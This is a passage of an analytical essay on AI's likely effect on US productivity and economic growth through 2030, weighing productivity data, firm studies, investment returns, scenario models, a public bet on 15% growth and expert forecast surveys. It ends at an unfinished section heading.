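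Computers followed a similar path in the United States. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark that Fortune (2026) applies to AI. Productivity growth later rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, then fell to 1.0% in 2008–2017. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares inventions with such temporary effects to the light bulb, which raised growth only while its use was spreading.

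These cases support expecting a delay, but they are a poor guide to when the gains will arrive, because a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing when AI began. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

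### What the latest productivity figures can show

Output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In the third quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the 2007 to 2019 business cycle.

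It is probably a coincidence that the difference of 0.7 points almost equals Aghion and Bunel's estimate for AI. The faster growth is an average over a period that began three years before ChatGPT. It is also growth in output per hour, which rises when workers get more equipment even if TFP does not change. And growth slowed while AI use spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

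In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. That revision is about three times the annual effect that Acemoglu predicts from AI. Nobody will be able to see AI's effect in the national figures if he is right, and the figures will look much the same if the effect is twice as large.

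Lichtenberg (2026) reported in March, in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, that Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful relationship across the economy but did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Carollo and colleagues also see only a small effect so far, but they think large and persistent productivity effects are likely and that most of the transition is still to come. Their evidence supports a low estimate for 2026, and they do not extend it to 2030.

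### What firms and workers report

Studies inside firms help explain how AI can bring large gains on particular tasks but small gains overall. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks on average with an AI assistant, according to Kommersant's *ИИ может добавлять работы* (2026). But a firm earns money from finished software, which also has to pass review and testing.

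Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had just adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. This comparison isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review. The amount of finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code changes needed revision.

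A result that rules out 12% is still consistent with 5% or 10%, which would be large for a whole industry. The firms studied had also only recently begun using agents. They may remove the bottleneck by reorganising or automating review, though the delay could then move to testing or to deciding what to build.

Outside software, many firms use AI but few use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia from November 2025 to January 2026 (dates from the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*). Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them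 1.5 hours, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5 points a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's annual figure, although it reflects executives' own judgment of productivity, not TFP. The gains may be about to arrive, but most of the executives have little reason to expect them from their own experience so far, so they may be repeating what everyone else predicts.

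Other surveys already find more benefit. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. Their later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), adds that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive, and that the benefits seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If so, Acemoglu's formula misses much of the effect, because it counts only cost savings.

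Workers report modest gains from AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without it, and its researchers estimated a productivity increase of about 5%, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (2026). People are not good at judging how long a task would have taken, and they may not use the time they save to do more work. AI can also save one worker time but create extra work for another. Kommersant cites a survey of 1,150 US workers in which 40% had received AI-made material in the previous month that was too thin to use, and each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers did not compare this with the time the senders saved, so the net effect is unknown.

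Small online sellers have reported some of the largest gains. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers on a Chinese shopping platform that built AI tools into its software. According to Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* (2026), monthly sales rose by 51.6% among small firms that adopted the tools, relative to similar firms that did not. Higher sales do not necessarily mean higher profits, and some of the extra customers may have come from competitors. If the adopters' gains came entirely at other sellers' expense, national productivity would not change.

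### Spending compared with returns

The low productivity estimates are hard to reconcile with how much companies are investing. Hobbs and colleagues cite $736 billion of investment by five companies for 2025 and 2026. If all of it bought equipment that lasts five years, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the companies would need to earn about $194 billion a year from that equipment after running costs.

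US output is roughly 30 trillion dollars a year, so Acemoglu's 0.66% is worth about 200 billion. Acemoglu expects the full gain only after ten years. Even if it came immediately and AI companies kept all of it, it would barely repay two years of investment. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is worth about 2 trillion dollars a year, which would leave plenty for both investors and users.

This comparison is rough because the companies sell to the whole world, not all of their spending is for AI, and buildings last longer than chips. But if AI's benefits in other countries are as small as Acemoglu's estimate for the United States, many of these investments will probably lose money. The spending is good evidence that well-informed companies expect much larger benefits, but investors have overbuilt before, and each company also has reason to spend out of fear that a rival will get ahead.

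The build-out also affects economic statistics directly. Carollo and colleagues find that demand for data-centre components has pushed up prices enough to raise headline inflation. Heavy investment can also lower measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If investment raises capital stock growth by 1 percentage point and capital's share of income is a third, output growth has to rise by 0.33 points to keep TFP growth where it was. Half-idle data centres might not add that much output.

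### What the low end can still mean in late 2026

Experiments have found substantial gains from AI in programming, writing, customer service and analysis, mostly with models much weaker than the current ones, so the claim that AI is worth little is now very hard to defend. A forecaster can still reasonably expect AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US TFP growth through 2030. That would require most firms to keep using AI lightly, and checking and approval to absorb much of the time it saves. Both were true of many firms in 2026, and electricity and computers took much longer than four years to raise productivity.

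The main reason to doubt this forecast is that it depends on those bottlenecks lasting while AI keeps improving. An agent that can review code or check a report removes part of the obstacle that held back earlier agents. If the gains executives expect arrive on time and show up in TFP, they would also push AI's contribution well past 0.1 points. Acemoglu's figure therefore works better as a plausible low case than as a central forecast.

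A collapse in investment would make low measured value more likely, but would not guarantee it. Companies would train fewer large models and might raise prices to stay solvent. But their data centres and existing models would remain, and new owners who bought them cheaply could charge less. Users could then become more productive even as investors lost heavily.

A forecast of "little measurable value" has to specify whether it concerns AI's true contribution to growth or the effect economists can detect. AI could add 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth while official revisions and other causes of growth hide it. A forecast that economists would find no clear effect would then be right, even though a forecast of a true contribution below 0.1 points would be wrong. Finding no clear effect is considerably more likely than a true contribution that small, so a forecaster should give it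 a separate, higher probability.

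## The high end: rapid economic transformation by 2030

The US economy grows by about 2% a year, and some people who work on AI think AI could raise that rate at least fivefold. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue against such forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said AI could push annual growth to something like 10–15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which allows for 30% or more in the decade ahead.

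The argument for such growth by 2030 has four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most cognitive tasks.
2. Firms put it to work quickly and across the whole economy.
3. The tasks that still need people do not hold output back.
4. AI speeds up research on AI, so that new capabilities arrive within a few years.

The first three all have to hold. A forecaster who gave each of them a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, would give all three together only a 12.5% chance. The fourth is not strictly necessary, but it makes the first much more likely to hold by 2030.

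### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the first three premises. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company behind Claude, published the paper in September 2026. Its model runs to January 2030 and has modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to these scenarios and say they are not predictions.

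The model's core resembles Acemoglu's formula:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × cost saving on it (in logarithms)

Labour's share is 60%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60% of that work, and the logarithmic saving is 0.8, so productivity on the work more than doubles. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4%, and the model's exact answer is 13.4%.

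| In January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
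| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Whether a scenario counts as transformation depends on the threshold. Growth in the substantial scenario is 2.7 times the no-AI rate, just short of tripling. Even in the extreme scenario, growth is 7.7 times the no-AI rate, below the tenfold threshold that Sarma and colleagues describe.

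Workers do badly in the extreme scenario even though the economy booms. About 62% of US employees do cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), the only kind that AI directly affects in the model. Firms automate much of this work. The displaced workers look for jobs in fields such as construction or care, which are hard to switch into, and wages in their old occupations fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers end up unemployed. If wages adjusted instantly, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI. Wages rise in other jobs because a richer economy wants more of that work and AI does not supply it. Workers as a whole receive 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large, which is roughly 60% of the original economy and about what they would have earned without AI, so the whole gain goes to the owners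 of capital.

TFP accounts for less than half of the extreme scenario's extra GDP. Most of the rest comes from investment. Automated work needs computers and buildings, so the return on them rises, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

That 56% increase in capital is hard to believe. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 times annual output. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts GDP without AI at $33.6 trillion in January 2030, which implies about $117 trillion of capital. Another 56% is $66 trillion, or about two years of the country's output, and most of it would have to arrive after 2027. Even the substantial scenario needs about $16 trillion more. By comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite $736 billion of investment by five companies over two years. Falling chip prices would reduce the cost, and foreign investors could pay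 part of it. Korinek and colleagues say they assume a stronger supply of capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, because world markets finance computing equipment and firms can build it in a year or two. When they assume a much weaker supply, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, and entered their answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. The public has no special knowledge of 2030, so this match is only weak evidence for that scenario.

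### Capability is ahead of adoption

The first premise has the most evidence, though AI is still weaker at tasks whose success is hard to check. The second premise is much further from being true.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that firms used it for about 10% of that work, so AI was doing about 1.4% of all work. That share has to reach 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The range of tasks AI affects would have to grow 3.6-fold and firms' rate of use sixfold, so adoption has to grow more than capability.

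These starting values are rough. The 14% is based on how people used Claude at work in late 2025, with assistance counted as half of full use, so it is probably too low for late 2026. The 10% is a judgement based on a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI, most of them for only a few tasks.

Better AI cannot make up for slow adoption. If AI could do every cognitive task in the economy by 2030 but firms used it for only a fifth of that work, it would do about 12% of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) quotes Korinek as saying that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

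Adoption could speed up if AI agents can read a company's files and learn its procedures like a new employee, because they would then require less reorganising than chatbots and coding assistants have. But someone would still have to give the agents access, check their work and take responsibility for mistakes, and few firms had arranged this by late 2026.

### When half the tasks become nearly free

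Suppose an economy of 100 workers makes only houses. Each house takes one year of a designer's work and one year of a builder's, so 50 designers and 50 builders finish 50 houses a year. AI then reduces the labor needed for design to almost nothing. The builders can still finish only 50 houses a year, so output does not rise until designers retrain as builders. If 10 of them have retrained by 2030, the economy makes 60 houses a year, an increase of 20%. Once all 50 have retrained, it makes 100, and further improvements in AI design cannot raise output any more.

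In this example, almost all spending now goes on building, the bottleneck that AI has not improved. Economists call this shift in spending towards whatever stays expensive a Baumol effect.

Real economies are less rigid. Cheap design might produce houses that need less building work, for example. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, as in the housing example. If half of all tasks, measured by cost, become free and σ is below 1, output rises to

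2^(σ / (1 − σ)) times its old level if the displaced workers produce nothing else, or

2^(1 / (1 − σ)) times its old level if they all move to the remaining tasks.

| σ | Output if displaced workers produce nothing else | Output if all of them move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.38 times |
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | 4.00 times |

Conversable Economist (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives the same result when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.2 and workers do not move. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is 1 or higher, output has no ceiling. How much bottlenecks matter therefore depends heavily on σ, and economists have not settled its value.

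Bottlenecks also limit the level of output more directly than its growth rate. If AI doubled output, growth would average 4.7% a year if the doubling took 15 years and 19% if it took four. A bottleneck can therefore rule out decades of explosive growth and still allow a short burst before 2030. The main obstacles to a burst are slow adoption, slow retraining and the time it takes to build capital.

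### Moll and Imas's reply

Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capability that technologists predicted is already happening and will continue. They accept that double-digit economic growth is possible in theory. In a textbook growth model, each new machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can replace the workers too, this limit goes away and growth can explode.

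They argue that five assumptions must all hold for this to happen in practice:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. They may instead spend more on goods that need scarce physical inputs, on jobs too messy to automate, or on services they value because a person provides them.
- Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
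- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much economic value.
- AI has to automate research and development so thoroughly that technology itself grows explosively.

The first, second and fifth assumptions correspond to premises in the argument for rapid growth. The other two are ways the argument could fail even if all four premises held. If automation cut office workers' incomes, they would spend less, and firms might see no reason to expand. Korinek and colleagues leave such shortfalls in demand out of their model, along with financial crises and catastrophes, so the extreme scenario may overstate growth for a given amount of automation.

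Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They advise first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, which they would already consider massive. An economy growing 16.6% a year would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

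This exercise is a good check on careless forecasts but weak evidence for any particular number. A tenfold increase may seem absurd only because no economy has grown that fast before. Moll and Imas say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

A person could also accept their baseline for the whole 15 years and still expect almost no acceleration by 2030. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, the economy could still double in 15 years by growing an average of 6.1% a year over the next ten.

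Data-centre construction, however, is already adding to growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a Business Today figure that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points of US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. Construction adds to growth only while the spending keeps rising.

### Why the bottleneck may not last

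The best answer to Moll and Imas is that AI may eventually do the remaining tasks too. In the housing example, the ceiling disappears once robots can build. The example also assumes that machines do not multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. An economy might double its computers, robots and factories in a few years, which it can't do with its population. If those machines and factories can do all the work, doubling them at least doubles output, and the extra output pays for more. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that they do not decisively rule out explosive growth.

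Full automation may not be necessary either. Epoch AI, the research organisation where both of them worked, built a growth model called GATE in which growth passes 30% a year once AI does about 50–70% of tasks. Its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, but growth usually still accelerates greatly with much tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI also describes the speed of these results as far too aggressive to be plausible, so they are better evidence that partial automation could be enough than of when growth would accelerate.

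Firms would have a strong reason to automate the work that remains a bottleneck. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages for work that AI cannot do rise by a third, which makes a robot that can do it more valuable. Their model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so it could understate growth if those come early.

This answer refutes the claim that bottlenecks must hold growth down forever, but rapid growth by 2030 would require factories to build millions of capable robots within four years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts that chance above 50%. Moll and Imas have the stronger case for 2030, but it weakens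 with each year added to the forecast.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticises one bottleneck model for treating ideas about AI like any other ideas, which means that AI cannot improve AI in the model. The model also relies on more than 40 years of past data, which may not describe an economy with the AI of the last few years. Whether this criticism holds depends on how much AI is already speeding up its own development.

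### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence from the leading companies is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the estimates.

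Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capability had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

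These statements conflict less than they seem to. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI could help a lot and still only keep progress at its old pace. The two companies may also differ, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI does best. METR's evidence is more direct than a remark in an interview, but it comes from one company over a short period.

A doubling of the pace also differs from progress that keeps accelerating by itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled when progress would accelerate this way if the number of computers and human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also become more efficient, so that the same computers do more research. If only capability improved, the same computers would be spread over more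 tasks. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would become a bottleneck, like the builders in the housing example.

Tadepalli estimated a rate of return for each requirement, or how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself only if both returns are above 1, because each round of research then yields more than enough progress to drive the next. The estimates were 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. That share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

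The 49% is not the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030, because the model gives no date and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computers for training and experiments slows research. Even an explosion in AI research would mainly support the first premise, and its effect on GDP would still depend on adoption and bottlenecks.

Faster research outside AI would probably also take time to raise growth. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, inventors' share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged. Korinek and colleagues build this pattern into their model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research leaves the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030.

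Korinek and colleagues' result doesn't count against the fourth premise, because their model has no loop in which AI research improves AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves. The model takes any such progress as a starting assumption, so it can show how that progress would affect the economy but not how likely it is.

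### The bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet, made in August 2026, on whether AI will cause explosive growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell by 10% and then rose by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above the old peak, and the bet would continue.

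The fast-growth side staked $60,000 in total and the other side $240,000. MacAskill, for example, loses $10,000 to Moll if growth stays below the threshold. If it doesn't, Moll gives $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. With p as the probability of fast growth, the bet breaks even when

40,000 × p = 10,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20%. EconoTimes carried a later, second-hand account that named some different participants and put Moll's own bet at $80,000 against $20,000, but the odds were still four to one.

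On money alone, MacAskill's side should accept these odds if it puts the chance above 20%, and Moll's side should if it puts the chance below. Neither side has to believe the chance is 20%, and Moll could think it is 2%. The break-even point is also approximate. In a world of explosive growth, people would be richer and investments would pay more, so an extra $100,000 would matter less to Albanie or Cohen, which gives them a reason to demand better odds than their beliefs alone would require. But some participants may have accepted worse odds for the publicity.

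The bet's threshold is close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. They report growth of 15.4% as a logarithmic change, which is 16.6% as an ordinary percentage, or about 16% per person. MacAskill's side would therefore win in early 2030 if that scenario came true, but the bet runs for almost four years after that.

So 20% is too high an estimate for 2030. If the chance of passing the threshold were the same in every month of the bet, a 20% chance by the end of 2033 would mean about a 12% chance by the end of 2030. But AI will probably be more capable and more widely used in 2033 than in 2027, so most of the 20% belongs to the later years, and the chance by the end of 2030 should be well below 12%.

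## How much probability experts give each outcome, and how to combine them

The bet on 15% growth involved only a handful of people. For a broader view, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent about eight hours on average forecasting the US economy. They also gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

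- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

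A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms need not have adopted it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters' average probability | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| The public's average probability | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |
| Economists' median forecast of annual US growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

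*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, and the economists gave them 61%.

When economists forecast growth without assuming a scenario, their median was 2.5% a year, with a 10% chance of less than 1.0% and a 10% chance of more than 4.0%. The scenario forecasts are consistent with this, because

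0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 5.5%. AI experts and superforecasters both had a median growth forecast of 3.7% for that scenario. The US economy has grown that fast before, averaging about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973.

These forecasts are five-year averages, so they look lower than the final-year growth rates in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. If the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, growth over the five years to January 2030 averages about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.6% in the substantial one and 7.9% in the extreme one. The economists' median forecast for rapid progress is close to the substantial scenario. The extreme scenario is well above their 90th percentile, so by the median economist's forecasts it has less than a 10% chance even with rapid progress, and about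 1% or less overall.

Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited limits on energy, chips and data-centre construction, trade wars and an ageing population. Some thought rapid progress could lower growth by causing unrest, war or large numbers of people to leave the workforce. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these problems.

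### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues measured how much each of these contributes to the disagreement. They fitted a distribution to each economist's forecasts, merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and then split the variance (a measure of spread) of all the growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

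| Share of the variance in economists' growth forecasts | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth at a given level of AI capability | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which level of capability arrives | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread exists because each economist considers a wide range of growth rates possible. Disagreement between economists accounts for about 16% of the spread, and nearly all of that disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow with a given level of AI. In 2025, by contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

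Part of this result follows from how little these economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But rapid progress raises their growth forecasts by only about 1 percentage point, so moving from 6.7% to 20% adds 0.13 points to expected growth. If they thought rapid progress would add 10 points, the same difference in probability would add 1.3 points.

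The scenarios are also broad, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may picture different kinds of AI. The calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents' written explanations showed a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios.

Other groups do disagree sharply about AI itself. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic employees with the US adults from Korinek and colleagues' survey. Ninety-one percent of the employees and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected 28%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do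 more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. New test results could therefore narrow the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public while leaving most of the economists' disagreement in place.

### LEAP's forecasts for AGI and for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports longer-range forecasts from the LEAP panel's eighth survey, held in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75%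 chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline figure.

Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, comparable to electricity, 24% to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to lower levels, such as level 7, which includes credit cards. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. The top three levels add up to 70%, far more than the 20% chance experts gave to AGI by 2039, so the experts must expect AI to matter as much as electricity even if it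 falls short of AGI.

Over the previous nine months, the experts' average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. These answers support a large effect by 2040 but are only weak evidence about 2030.

### What LEAP's scenario question measured

LEAP had used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in its first survey in 2025, and critics found two problems with the question. One was that it asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The answers were predicted shares of votes, which can differ greatly from probabilities, but the announcement *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

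Suppose someone is certain that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress, 45% moderate and 25% slow. That person would answer 30% for rapid progress while seeing no chance that it will get the most votes. Another person might see a 51% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that nobody does. That person could reasonably answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely share.

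The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, so people who expected a plateau had no suitable option. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" also covers progress slower or faster than the scenarios describe, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. For software, the objection looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the 12-hour time horizon METR measured in February 2026 already exceeds the slow scenario's day-long jobs. METR's tests did not cover the scenario's household robots.

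Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, so their 14% doesn't have the vote-share problem. But it is the chance that the rapid-progress scenario will match reality best of the three, which could happen without every capability in its description being achieved. They also report that LEAP panellists in February 2026 gave rapid progress higher probabilities than their own respondents had, though the two groups made similar economic forecasts.

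### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI, rather than pick a side between early and late. He counts AI as transformative when it could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

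One of Ord's arguments is that informed people have kept disagreeing. In early 2025 Amodei thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, whereas Ord cites Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that people on the other side have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly, even though among equals the other person is right about half the time.

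Ord also argues that many of these experts' own forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo is known for expecting advanced AI soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

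*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP's first report, supports both arguments. Across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people stressing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both statements are true under Ord's distribution.

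Ord's distribution over dates for transformative AI is broad, but that doesn't imply even odds for 2030; it gives only about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. Uncertainty also doesn't justify choosing any convenient number, because a forecaster who adopts Ord's distribution has to accept the definite probabilities it puts on both early and late dates.

### When to discount an expert

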